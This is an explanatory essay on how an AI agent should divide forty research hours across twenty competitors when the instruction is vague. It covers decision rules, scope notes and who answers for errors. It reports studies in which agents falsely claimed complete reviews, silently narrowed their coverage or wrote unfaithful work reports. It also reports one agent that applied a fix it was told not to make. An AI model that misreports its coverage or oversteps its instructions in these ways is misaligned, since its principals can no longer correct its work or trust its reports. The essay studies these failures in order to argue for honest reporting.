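Suppose one hour teaches the agent almost nothing about a competitor, and five hours aren't enough to reach a conclusion. The mixed split then produces fifteen useless profiles and five unfinished ones, and scores 40 whether breadth or depth matters.

| Split | Average at even odds | Maximum regret | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 60 | 60 | 30 |
| Narrow | 55 | 70 | 20 |
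| Mixed, scoring 40 and 40 | 40 | 50 | 40 |

Wide now has the highest expected score. Mixed never has the highest, because at every value of q either Wide or Narrow averages at least 57. Mixed is still the best choice under the minimax regret and worst-case rules, because although it is certain to fall 50 points short of the best available review, it avoids a chance of falling 60 short.

Savage's condition reveals the problem, since 50 is not small compared with 60 and 70. Comparing Mixed with a weighted coin toss reveals it too. Savage allows random choice between options, and an agent that picked Wide with probability 0.54 and Narrow otherwise would average about 58 under either aim, with a maximum regret of 32. That beats the poor Mixed under both cautious rules, but not the original Mixed. The agent doesn't need to toss a coin, though. If it has any probabilities for the two aims, a toss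 can't average more than the better of Wide and Narrow, so it should pick the better one.

Wide is also the best choice in the range of 30% to 70%. Its maximum regret there is 21, compared with 31 for Narrow and 32 for the poor Mixed, so even the regret rule switches to Wide. This assumes that her score is a weighted average, and a manager who strongly dislikes lopsided reviews might disagree.

Minimax regret can also change its choice when an option is added that it would never pick. Savage credits this objection to Herman Chernoff and compares it to telling a butcher that, since he has geese, you will take a duck instead of a chicken. Suppose the agent could also produce a bare price table, which would score 100 if breadth matters and 0 if depth does. Minimax regret wouldn't choose the table, because its maximum regret is 90, but the table raises the best score for breadth from 90 to 100.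 The maximum regret of the poor Mixed then rises to 60, level with Wide, and if Mixed had scored 39 instead of 40, the rule would have switched to Wide. Savage replied that nobody claimed the rule found the best option. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) adds that a limit on regret for one set of options doesn't generally hold for another, so the agent has to recalculate if the manager allows 60 hours next time.

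Mixed won on the original table because it scored 70 and 65, not because it lies between the other two splits. An agent that compromises out of habit would choose Mixed in both cases and would be wrong in the second. Some models lean towards the middle. *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions* (2024) found strong signs that GPT-4 favoured whichever of three job candidates had the most balanced qualifications, and weaker signs in GPT-3.5. Both models are old, but *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026), which tested 12 models on other effects of context, found that such effects remained strong in frontier models and that step-by-step reasoning could increase them. The agent can guard against this by scoring each split separately before it sees the three side by side.

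### A minimum for every item

Some rules work with rougher scores. Simon argued that people rarely have the information to find the best option and instead look for one that is good enough, an approach now known as satisficing. *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* gives the example of a man selling his house who sets an acceptable price and takes an offer that exceeds it. For someone with several aims that have no common measure, an option is satisfactory only if it meets a separate minimum for each.

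If the minimum is 60 on both breadth and depth, only the original Mixed passes. If it is 70, nothing does. Simon expects people to lower their standards when they can't find anything satisfactory, but an agent that lowers both minimums together until something passes will always choose the option whose lower score is highest, and so would choose even the poor Mixed. The agent should therefore base the minimum on what the manager can use. If she can't use a review that scores below 50, the poor Mixed is certain to fail, while Wide and Narrow each have a chance of succeeding.

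In hours, the rule is to give every competitor a basic look before giving any competitor more.

| Minimum per competitor | Hours used on all twenty | Hours left | Thorough reviews the rest will pay for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 | 30 | 4 |
| 1 hour | 20 | 20 | 2, with 6 hours over |
| 2 hours | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 hours | 60 | None | Not possible |

The split depends mostly on the size of the minimum. A 30-minute minimum gives a result close to Narrow, and a two-hour minimum gives Wide. The agent can use the trial review to find out how long it takes to produce a profile worth reading. If it takes three hours, the agent can't give all twenty a useful look and should cover fewer.

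### What the principal or the trade normally does

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's instructions to a contract. A promise to deliver peas next Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes, but nobody thinks it requires delivery after a hurricane destroys the crop. People leave such gaps because they can't foresee everything, because planning for every case takes too much effort, or because they expect to renegotiate once they know more. Custom and law supply the missing terms, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want AI systems to learn to fill gaps in the same way.

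New York's commercial code ranks the evidence. Under the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), the express terms come first, then how the parties have behaved under the present agreement, then their earlier dealings, and finally the regular practice of the trade. The code applies to contracts, but the order is sensible for an agent too:

1. **What she wrote.** She asked for all twenty, in depth, which doesn't settle the split.
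2. **What she has accepted under this instruction.** If the review is a monthly job and she has taken three Mixed reviews without complaint, the agent should produce a fourth.
3. **What she chose in earlier jobs.** If she asked for short profiles of all her suppliers last year, that favours Wide.
4. **What analysts in her industry normally deliver.** The code requires whoever relies on a trade practice to prove that it exists, and an agent shouldn't invent one either.

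Her acceptance counts only if she knew what she was getting and had a chance to object, which the code also requires. If the earlier reviews didn't state that fifteen competitors had received an hour each, her silence is weak evidence that she accepted them.

### Work that suits every split

The agent can also postpone part of the decision by first giving each competitor the fewest hours that any of the three splits would give it. That is two hours for each of the five main competitors and none for the others, or ten hours in all. Wide, Narrow and Mixed are all still possible afterwards. Five copies starting at 7 pm would finish this work at 9 pm.

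The agent's next hours of work will rule out one option. Spending three more hours on each of the five would rule out Wide, and spending an hour on each of the other fifteen would rule out Narrow. Either way, the agent can leave the final choice until midnight, but the order of work doesn't determine that choice. If the trial review has shown that Mixed is poor and the agent's default is Wide, the agent should move on to the other fifteen at nine.

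### Three meanings of "conservative"

People often say that an agent in doubt should be conservative, but they mean different things by it.

In research on side effects, a conservative agent changes as little as possible beyond its task. *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) gives the agent a set of additional goals and scores each action by

reward for the task − λ × change in the agent's ability to achieve the other goals, compared with doing nothing

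where a larger λ makes the agent more cautious. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines conservative agency as pursuing the main goal while preserving the ability to pursue others, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) still uses the word in much the same way.

In decision theory, the cautious choice is the one with the smallest maximum regret, although Regan and Boutilier use "conservative" only for plans that follow the worst-case rule. In everyday use, a conservative agent does only what was literally requested.

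These can all conflict. Suppose the manager also told the agent to save each profile in the sales team's shared database, where each new profile replaces the old entry and any notes the team has added to it.

| Split | Old entries replaced | Maximum regret | Singles out competitors she didn't name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide | 20 | 60 | No |
| Narrow | 5 | 70 | Yes |
| Mixed | 20 | 25 | Yes |

An instruction to "be conservative" would support any of the three splits. Narrow has the fewest side effects, Mixed has the smallest maximum regret, and Wide assumes the least beyond her words, since she never said that five competitors mattered more.

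The agent should deal with the side effects first, because permanently losing notes is much worse than spending an hour on the wrong competitor. Here it can copy the old entries before replacing them, which largely removes the case for Narrow. It can then use regret to choose between Wide and Mixed. The literal reading is most useful as a check, because it would rule out a split that dropped competitors she expressly asked for.

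### Whether a cautious default is neutral

A critic could say that caution only hides the agent's own values. The agent assigned the scores, chose to score only breadth and depth, and treated a point of breadth as equal to a point of depth.

Counting side effects doesn't avoid this. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan pointed out that almost anything an AI system does will alter the weather a year later, and nobody would call that a side effect. Deliberately sending a hurricane into a city would surely be one. The difference seems to be that people care about the city. His guest, Victoria Krakovna, thought that a measure of side effects probably couldn't be both useful and independent of human values. Arbital's *Low impact* also treats the choice of which effects matter as dependent on values, but expresses the hope that "have fewer side effects" has a simple core that a system could learn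 with a manageable amount of training.

There is also evidence that a model's compromises can lean to one side. *Silent Arbitration* (Lee, Kum and colleagues, 2026) tested five small and mid-sized models on pairs of opposing roles with equal authority, such as a helpful assistant and a cautious one. The models followed one role and dropped the other in 45% of responses, and compromised in 30%. Of the compromises, 35% favoured one role. When the models had to explain something both statistically and in plain language, 45% of their compromises leaned towards plain language. Half of all responses never mentioned a conflict, although the models raised it 96% of the time when asked directly whether the roles were compatible. Larger models may behave differently, but an agent shouldn't assume that its manager would consider its compromise balanced.

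The critic is right that the agent can't keep values out of the choice, but this is equally true of stopping, splitting the hours evenly or tossing a coin, so it isn't a reason to prefer any of those. The agent can check how much its own judgement matters. On the original table, minimax regret picks Mixed unless a point of breadth is worth more than 3 points of depth, or a point of depth is worth more than 2.8 points of breadth, so the agent could be badly wrong about the manager's values and still make the same choice. With the poor Mixed, the rule picks Wide if a point of breadth is worth more than 1.2 points of depth, and Narrow if a point of depth is worth more than 1.4 points of breadth. The result then depends on how the agent weighs breadth against depth, and the manager's choices in earlier jobs are a better guide than the rule.

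## Stating the choice so that the principal can correct it

When the manager opens the review in the morning, she will be reading a Mixed split that the agent chose without her. She can object to that choice only if she knows about it. The agent can tell her in a scope note, a short statement delivered with the work that explains what the agent covered, how deeply, what it left out and why. However, when Wen and colleagues tested research agents on vague questions, runs in which the agent stated an assumption mostly did worse than runs in which it didn't notice the vagueness.

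### How research agents handle a vague question

Wen and colleagues based their test, UNDERSPEC-DR, on real questions. For two weeks, three junior researchers used DR Tulu, an agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations, in their own work. When a report missed the point, they rewrote the question and tried again. They produced 203 pairs of first and final questions, and in 176 of these the final question added information. Of those 176 first questions, 45% lacked scope, 37% lacked a precise technical term, and 33% lacked a preference about the answer. About a fifth lacked more than one of these.

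A language model then removed the same kinds of information from nearly 900 questions in three existing test sets. Three agents answered both the complete and the vague versions. The vague versions in the table lack all three kinds of information, and the scores measure each answer against the complete question.

| Test set | Agent | Score: complete → vague | Noticed nothing | Stated an assumption | Asked |
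|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchQA | DR Tulu | 0.79 → 0.29 | 87% | 13% | <1% |
| ResearchQA | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.61 → 0.22 | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| ResearchQA | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.84 → 0.33 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | DR Tulu | 0.48 → 0.31 | 86% | 13% | 1% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.52 → 0.38 | 73% | 14% | 13% |
| ScholarQA-Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.44 → 0.21 | 84% | 16% | <1% |
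| DeepResearch Bench | DR Tulu | 0.46 → 0.26 | 48% | 51% | 1% |
| DeepResearch Bench | GPT-5.4 with tools | 0.39 → 0.21 | 55% | 33% | 13% |
| DeepResearch Bench | Tongyi DeepResearch | 0.43 → 0.26 | 80% | 18% | 2% |

In most runs, the agent showed no sign of noticing the gap. When it did, it usually made an assumption and carried on, although on ResearchQA, GPT-5.4 asked more often than it assumed.

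When questions were vague, the agents also jumped between sides of a topic more often and narrowed their searches less. They found more new documents but did not use them more in later searches. More of their search terms came from neither the question nor anything they had read, so these terms presumably came from the model's training.

A reader couldn't have spotted the problem by checking the citations. The share of cited documents that supported the claims hardly changed, from 50% to 51% for DR Tulu and from 71% to 69% for GPT-5.4. In one example, the complete question was about using an inhaled drug to stop bleeding after a tonsillectomy, and DR Tulu's answer scored 0.83. When the question didn't mention the tonsillectomy, DR Tulu wrote largely about bleeding in the lungs and scored 0.42.

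### Why stated assumptions went with worse answers

Wen and colleagues compared runs under four conditions: missing scope, vague terms, missing preferences, and all three together. In three of the four, runs in which the agent stated an assumption lost more quality than runs in which it noticed no gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that the cases differed in difficulty. An agent may overlook a gap because it is small and easy to fill correctly, and notice one because the question is hard to interpret.

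Invented numbers show how large a gap this could produce. Suppose 80 of 100 vague questions are mild cases that lower any answer's score by 10 points, and 20 are severe ones that lower it by 40, whether or not the agent states an assumption. If it states an assumption in 8 mild cases and 12 severe ones, those runs lose an average of (8 × 10 + 12 × 40) / 20 = 28 points. The other runs lose an average of (72 × 10 + 8 × 40) / 80 = 13. Even if stating an assumption recovered 5 points each time, the runs with a stated assumption would look 10 points worse on average.

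The comparison has two other weaknesses. It pools all the agents and test sets, although agents stated assumptions far more often on DeepResearch Bench than on ResearchQA, so differences between the test sets may explain part of the gap. Also, nobody could reply to the agents, so the test could not measure the main benefit of stating an assumption, which is that someone can correct it.

To separate the effect of stating an assumption from selection, researchers could give one agent the same vague question many times and, in a random half of the runs, tell it to write down its main assumption before searching. They would then compare all the runs in each half, including any that ignored the instruction. Because both halves answer the same question, difficulty couldn't explain a difference. Writing down one reading early might also harm the results by stopping the agent from considering others.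 In a further random half of each group, a reader would see the agent's progress and could reply once, which would show how much a correction helps.

Without such an experiment, the result is a weak argument for hiding assumptions. It is a better argument for asking a question when the principal can answer it, because stating a wrong assumption doesn't make the answer right.

### What the note has to tell her

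A scope note should go above the review's summary, because many readers don't get far. In *WAYPOINT*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans that coding agents write before starting work. Six of them skimmed the plans, limited their reading time or reviewed them quickly. One read at most a page before accepting, and later lost 30 minutes because of a skipped section. The manager should also get the information in the note before the work starts, when a change wastes no work, as she did in the message that offered her A or B.

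The note should name the alternatives that the agent rejected. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), people checked the work of a web-browsing agent. Several liked seeing its assumptions, and one explained that they showed other options, whereas citations only let a reader retrace the agent's steps. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find, which is a reason to list what is missing.

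Finally, the note should give the time that switching would take. A manager who knows that another full review takes seven hours can decide at once whether she wants it. This recommendation is a judgement, since neither study tested it.

Here is a bad note for the competitor review:

> "This in-depth review covers all twenty competitors, drawing on a wide range of sources. The level of detail varies with the information available. I made reasonable assumptions where your instructions left room for interpretation."

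And a better one:

> "You asked for all twenty competitors in depth, which would take 160 hours, but I had 40. I spent five hours on each of the five that took the most customers from us last year, and one hour on each of the other fifteen. I decided against two hours on each because that would be too little to explain why we lost customers, and against full reviews of five because that would leave no time for the rest. No competitor got the full eight hours. I didn't read the accounts for the fifteen, so their pages are only a first look. A full review would take seven more hours for each of them. Which of the fifteen, if any, do you need in full?"

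The bad note's claim about depth is false for at least fifteen competitors. It also gives the available information as the reason for the uneven detail, when the agent decided where the detail would go. It mentions assumptions without stating them, so the manager can't correct them.

Felder and colleagues built a planning tool along similar lines. Its plans open with what they exclude and what the agent couldn't inspect, and they list assumptions and rejected alternatives. Sixteen developers made 83 separate comments and requests with it, compared with 54 using the ordinary planning modes of Claude Code and Codex. The extra requests mostly concerned what the software should do and how to test it. But reviewing and revising took 18 minutes on average instead of 8. The developers also did no better on a quiz about the code and the plan, so a note that makes it easier to object doesn't necessarily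 help the reader understand the work.

### When the account of coverage is false or missing

Agents often describe their own coverage wrongly. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five file-review jobs, such as a security audit. The files were short enough for every model to take in, and the instructions asked the agent to report how it had scoped its review. The researchers counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. They also planted defects in the files to see what each review missed.

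| What happened | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent covered every file | 32% | 32% |
| It left files unread and admitted it | 13% | 77% |
| It left files unread and didn't mention it | 19% | 42% |
| It left files unread and claimed a complete review | 36% | 58% |

Four out of five incomplete reviews were misleading, ranging from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Reviews with an acknowledged gap missed the most defects, so acknowledging a gap isn't a sign of thorough work, but it does let the reader know not to rely on the review.

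The third row of the table is silent narrowing. In the competitor review, it would be a document titled "Our competitors" with seventeen profiles. The manager would notice the omissions only by counting the profiles against her list, and she has little reason to count. The fourth row is a false claim of full coverage, which is harder to detect because the document looks complete. Someone can detect it by comparing the claim with the log of what the agent opened.

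A true claim about breadth can also mislead about depth. Among the runs that covered every file, 18% read less than half of the text. An agent that glanced once at each competitor's home page could accurately say "I covered all twenty", so the note should also give the hours spent.

Using several copies of an agent doesn't solve this. In a separate test of six models, Smyth and colleagues required some agents to delegate work to subagents. More of these agents' reviews covered every file, but 83% to 100% of the incomplete ones, depending on the model, were still misleading. An agent that divides the night's work among five copies should therefore compile its note from their logs rather than their summaries.

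These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the jobs to make thorough reading tedious. Newer models may also do better. But Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, checked 435 reports that coding agents had written for real developers in everyday work, and found that 37% contained at least one false or unsupported claim.

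They also studied 339 claims that agents withdrew or corrected after a user objected. The most common kind, about a third, overstated how complete the work was. One agent reported "All changes are in place" after replacing a text box with a drop-down menu, but two other controls on the same page still used text boxes. Users typically had to send three more messages to sort out such a problem. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) collected 679 user complaints of agents misdescribing what they had done, including one about an agent that reported updating 15 files when it had updated only 14.

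Training may encourage this. Smyth and colleagues suggest that graders who can't check the work may prefer a report that sounds complete to one that admits a gap, though they didn't test the idea.

A false report can do more harm than the mistake it hides. In PHP Boy Scout's *The commit message was the whole instrument panel* (2026), a developer recounts asking an agent to diagnose a fault but not fix it. The agent fixed it anyway, then reported adding a file that already existed. He minded the report more, because he could easily undo an unwanted fix, but a wrong description would leave him wrongly believing he understood his own project.

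Another model can check the note before the principal sees it. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the record of the agent's work. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same underlying model caught only 60% when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. The manager's agent could run such a check on a hundred-word note very quickly.

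### When nobody reads the assumptions

An accurate statement of the choice doesn't help if the principal overlooks it. In an early study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, twelve people used a web agent to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. For six of them, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three of the six noticed, because the estimate was buried in a long account of the agent's steps. It is a sign of a buried assumption when a reader repeats the agent's figure as fact, or asks a question that is already answered on page 30 of the report.

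Listing the assumptions in one place has limited benefits. In the final study, another twelve people checked answers using either the ordinary record of steps or a version that added a list of requirements and assumptions. They found errors faster with the list, but they judged 77% of answers correctly with it and 73% without it, which is no meaningful difference. When they wrongly accepted an answer, they were more confident with the list, at 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The study was small, but it suggests that a list can reassure people who haven't checked what is on it.

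A principal is more likely to approve a long list of assumptions without checking it. One participant expected to check only some of the requirements because there were too many, and one of Felder and colleagues' interviewees had learned to keep pressing "Enter" when an agent repeatedly asked for confirmation. In the competitor review, a manager who replies "fine" to fifteen assumptions within a minute probably hasn't checked them. The agent should include an assumption in the note only if a different answer would change how it spends the hours, and put the most important one first. The note should say which five competitors the agent picked, while the currency it used for prices can go in an appendix.

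### How often people change a default

Even a principal who reads the note may leave the split alone. *Framing the Default* cites an analysis of published experiments which found that defaults had a standardised effect of 0.68, meaning roughly that the average person given a default leans towards that option more strongly than three quarters of people without one. *Social Care Insurance* describes a well-known case in which 86% of new employees were in their company's retirement plan a year after being hired if it had enrolled them automatically, compared with 49% if they had to sign up.

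People change defaults when they know what they want. In *The limits of defaults*, 13 of 15 children swapped apple slices for french fries, while only one swapped fries for apple slices. In *Nudge for (the Public) Good*, players in a laboratory game deleted 91% and 82% of the answers that researchers had typed in for them. A manager who can't rank breadth and depth has no such clear preference and will probably leave the default in place, like an employee who never fills in the pension form.

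Studies of agents' plans also suggest that users often accept the plan they are shown. In *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026) tested a spreadsheet agent that asked questions, turned any unanswered ones into assumptions and then showed the user a plan. Only 10 of 24 people changed the first plan, and only two edited it directly, though 14 said they liked being able to. Felder and colleagues mention an earlier coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans. Some of those plans were surely good, so approval rates can't show how many people accepted a choice they would have rejected on reflection.

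In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) come closer to measuring that. They gave 180 people advice on everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, and planted mistakes in some of it. Those who had first answered two clarifying questions were more satisfied, spent less time checking the advice and accepted more of it unchanged, including the mistakes. They were especially likely to miss a mistake on a topic that a question had covered. So if the manager had answered the agent's question about the five competitors, she might check that part of the review less carefully, which is a reason to repeat the choice in the note.

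People probably keep defaults partly because they take them as recommendations. The manager may think the agent chose Mixed because it knew what she needed, so the note shouldn't present the split as the right answer.

The specimen note ends with a question for a related reason. A manager seems more likely to answer "Which of the fifteen do you need in full?" than to respond to "Let me know if you'd like any changes". In the spreadsheet study, people answered 88 of the agent's 99 questions, but most left its plan unchanged. The comparison is imperfect because the questions came first and may have left less to change.

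## Answering for the choice

Suppose the agent used the Mixed split and missed a recent price cut for hospitals by one of the fifteen competitors that got only an hour. The manager relied on the review when she left her own prices unchanged, and her company lost a large hospital contract. Somebody now has to answer for that, which can mean giving reasons, admitting error, putting it right or bearing a penalty.

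### What an agent can answer for

| Meaning | What the agent can do | What people have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Giving reasons | Show why it chose the split | Keep logs that the agent can't alter |
| Admitting error | State what it got wrong | Apologise, if someone owes an apology |
| Putting it right | Do the missing research | Pay for the hours, and change the agent's instructions |
| Bearing a penalty | Nothing | Bear the loss, the fine or the damage to a career |

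An agent's reasons are more convincing if it wrote them down before anyone complained. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) warn in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind proposal, that a model's written reasoning doesn't always match what happens inside it. But a reviewer can at least compare the notes the agent made at the time with the log of what it did.

Admissions of error have a similar weakness. Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025), in *Chatbot apologies*, point out that chatbots tend to apologise when a user complains, whether or not the complaint is justified. So an agent's admission is informative only if the agent would also tell the manager when it had not made a mistake.

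An agent can't bear a penalty because it has no money or career to lose. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts such an agent with a human scientist, who knows her future depends on what she does now. When an agent fails, the people and institutions around it face the consequences.

Which of them should pay depends on what went wrong. The manager answers for the decisions she kept, such as the deadline, the budget and how she used the review. The company that runs the agent, which may be her own or a supplier, answers for the agent's permissions, instructions and logs. The developer answers for faults in the model that its customers can't see or fix, such as a tendency to overstate how much it has covered.

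This division is a judgement, and PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) describes the question of legal responsibility as wide open where consumers are harmed. But blaming the software has already failed in court. According to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Air Canada argued that its website's chatbot was a separate legal entity, but still had to answer for what the chatbot told a customer.

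### How delegation moves blame

People sometimes delegate to avoid blame, and experiments show that this can work. In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) put students in groups of four: a delegator, a possible delegate and two recipients. The delegator could divide 20 points fairly (5 each) or unfairly (9 each for himself and the delegate, 1 for each recipient), or let the delegate choose. One recipient could then give up a point to take up to seven from the others.

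In variations of the game, the delegator could hand the choice only to a die, or could not choose the unfair division himself. The table shows the average number of points recipients took away after an unfair division.

| Who or what chose the unfair division | Taken from the delegator | Taken from the delegate |
|---|---|---|
| The delegator | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The delegate | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A die, at the delegator's request | 2.98 | 0.68 |
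| The delegate, when the delegator could only be fair or delegate | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating the choice to another person moved most of the punishment to that person. When recipients could punish, 56% of those who could delegate did so, compared with 17% when recipients couldn't punish. In a ten-round version, recipients did not punish delegators more as they gained experience.

A delegate can attract blame even when none of the options is good. In *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, Oexl (2013) reports that recipients punished a delegate more when the delegate could choose only between two unfair outcomes than when the delegator chose directly. The manager's agent is in a similar position because no split gives her everything she asked for.

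Whether an AI agent is more like the delegate or the die affects how much blame stays with the manager. Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022), in *Hiding Behind Machines*, tested this with 149 people who solved puzzles that determined somebody else's pay. Each could use their own answers or delegate to another participant or an equally accurate algorithm. The person affected could then raise or lower the solver's pay by up to €4.

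After a failure, people who had relied on the algorithm received €1.30 on average, compared with €0.85 for people in the same group who had failed on their own. With a human delegate, the figures were €0.83 and €0.73, which is not a reliable difference. So the algorithm seems to have protected delegators better than a person did. But the result was only just statistically significant, and Feier and colleagues tested the two groups separately instead of comparing the size of the effects.

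By contrast, *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior?* (2025) found that people held selfish decision makers more responsible for following an AI system's advice than for following a human's, although they punished both groups equally. The difference may arise because someone who takes advice still makes the choice. How much blame the manager could shift to her agent remains unclear.

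### When vague goals make dishonesty easier

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) paid people according to the die rolls they reported, from 1 cent for a one to 6 cents for a six. Each person reported ten rolls that nobody else could see. The first study had 597 participants, some of whom had to let a machine report for them.

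| How participants reported | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| They reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| They told the machine what to report for each number | 75% |
| They chose example data to train the machine | 50% |
| They set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% |

More people cheated the less exactly they had to spell out the cheating. A second study, in which 801 people could choose whether to delegate, had very similar results.

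A study in which 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. But when told to cheat fully, Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time and three other models 98%, while human agents often refused even though complying paid more. Newer models may refuse more often.

Asking for "both" gives the manager some of the deniability that the dial gave those participants, though she isn't asking anyone to cheat. She can tell her board that she ordered thorough reviews of all twenty competitors without having written "skim fifteen of them". If the agent tells her plainly what it will leave out, she can't so easily avoid knowing.

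### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which the blame for a failure falls on the nearest human, who had little control over what happened. The term compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, because the person protects the technological system by absorbing the blame.

One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators shut off pumps supplying cooling water. Newspapers blamed human error, although the control room had no direct display of the water level in a crucial tank and managers had ignored a filter that kept clogging. Elish relies on case histories and press coverage, so her work shows how such blame arises but not how often.

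In the competitor review, the nearest human could be a junior analyst who forwards the document to the sales team. He didn't set the deadline or the split, but his name is on the email. The manager could end up in the same position if her company made her approve the agent's work without telling her what the agent left out. Tomašev and colleagues warn against adding people to a chain of delegation merely to absorb liability.

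### Did the manager accept the split?

One view is that a principal who won't rank breadth against depth has accepted any reasonable split between them. The manager knew about the shortfall and left it unresolved, so it would be unfair to let her name the right split after seeing the results. For a similar reason, the law protects an agent who follows a reasonable reading of an unclear order.

The opposing view is that the agent understood the conflict better than the manager did and owed her a warning. Only the agent knew which competitors it had given one hour and what it had skipped. The manager knew about the shortfall, but she didn't know which pages to distrust the next morning.

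Two versions of the review could have the same split, take the same hours and miss the same price cut. The first opens with the better scope note shown earlier, and she sets her prices without ordering any further research. The second has no note and is titled "In-depth review of twenty competitors".

We can compare the endings using Bartling and Fischbacher's measure of responsibility. Each person's responsibility is the increase in the chance of a bad outcome caused by their actions, divided by the total increase caused by everyone's actions. The total excludes any increase due to luck. The percentages below are invented.

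| Chance of a bad pricing decision | With a note | Without a note |
|---|---|---|
| Before the manager replies | 20% | 20% |
| After she says "both" | 30% | 30% |
| After the agent delivers the review | 30% | 60% |
| After she sets prices without further research | 60% | 60% |
| **Manager's share of the increase** | 40 of 40 points | 10 of 40 points |
| **Agent's share of the increase** | 0 of 40 points | 30 of 40 points |

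With the note, she is responsible for the whole increase. Without it, three quarters of the responsibility belongs to the agent, and so in practice to the company that runs it. The agent would also share responsibility in the first ending if it had picked the five main competitors carelessly. Bartling and Fischbacher designed the measure to predict whom people punish, and it did so better than measures based on outcomes or intentions, but it may predict punishment well without assigning responsibility fairly.

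Each view is partly right. By saying "both", the manager accepted the risk of a split between breadth and depth that she wouldn't have chosen, but not the risk of being misled about the split she got.

In the ending without a note, adding a general warning would not have solved the problem. In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for AI search summaries that falsely described two publishers as scams. Google, which plans to appeal, had pointed to its notice that AI can make mistakes. Boyd (2026), in *Is AI Responsible for Misleading Us?*, compares that defense to a friend who confidently gives you wrong directions and then reminds you that nobody is perfect. The manager needs to know which fifteen of the twenty profiles are thin, and a general warning would not identify them.

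### Whether "I take responsibility" means anything

A critic could say that an agent's "I take responsibility" is empty. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can't truly apologise, because an apology requires beliefs, intentions and a lasting commitment to do better. They add that such words can mislead users about who is responsible. The sentence may also help people escape blame, if Feier and colleagues are right that users are judged somewhat more leniently when a machine fails.

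Promises raise the same problem. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues that statements and promises always create commitments, but that when a chatbot makes them, it is unclear who, if anyone, is responsible. If the agent writes "I'll make sure this never happens again", the manager can't tell whether anyone is obliged to keep that promise.

The critic is right about the sentence, but a record of the agent's reasons and a repair are useful whoever bears the consequences of the choice. Seven more hours on the hospital competitor will give the manager the same profile whether or not the agent can feel regret. A record of how the agent chose the five can help the company improve the rule. Magnus and colleagues themselves allow that a better chatbot might credibly signal that it will avoid similar errors.

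This qualifies the earlier suggestion that an agent could offer to take responsibility for a manager who fears blame. The agent should also name the person or company that will answer for the result. In *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, participants distinguished between the code, the programmer and the company as possible sources of an error, so people may well notice if an apology blurs them. After the lost contract, the agent could write:

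> "I chose the five competitors by how many customers we lost to them last year. Using that rule, I missed another competitor's price cut last month. A full review of that competitor would take seven hours. The operations director is responsible for my work and can approve the review."

### Responsibility in a chain of agents

It is harder to tell who is responsible when an agent delegates work. The manager's agent might give each of its five copies four competitors, and one copy might miss the price cut. Under Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, an agent that delegates part of a task must check the result and answer for it, even if a subcontractor made the mistake. It also sends signed statements about its subcontractors' work to whoever gave it the task. The manager would then need an answer only from the agent she instructed.

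For long delegation chains, Tomašev and colleagues propose "liability firebreaks". These are set points where an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. The first option only works if a company or an insurer stands behind the agent. The second could stop the work while the manager sleeps. They want stricter firebreaks for actions that nobody can undo, so a sensible place for one is before the agent emails a review to the board, not before it divides the hours. They have not tested the framework.

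Other recent proposals cover parts of the same problem:

- *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a digital credential that ties an agent to a responsible human. It expires at a set time, and the human can revoke it earlier.
- *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) offers a formal method for distributing errors among the agents in a chain.
- *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) points to corporate law, which can hold a firm liable instead of its individual employees. This seems the most practical model for five copies of one agent, since dividing the blame among them would achieve nothing.

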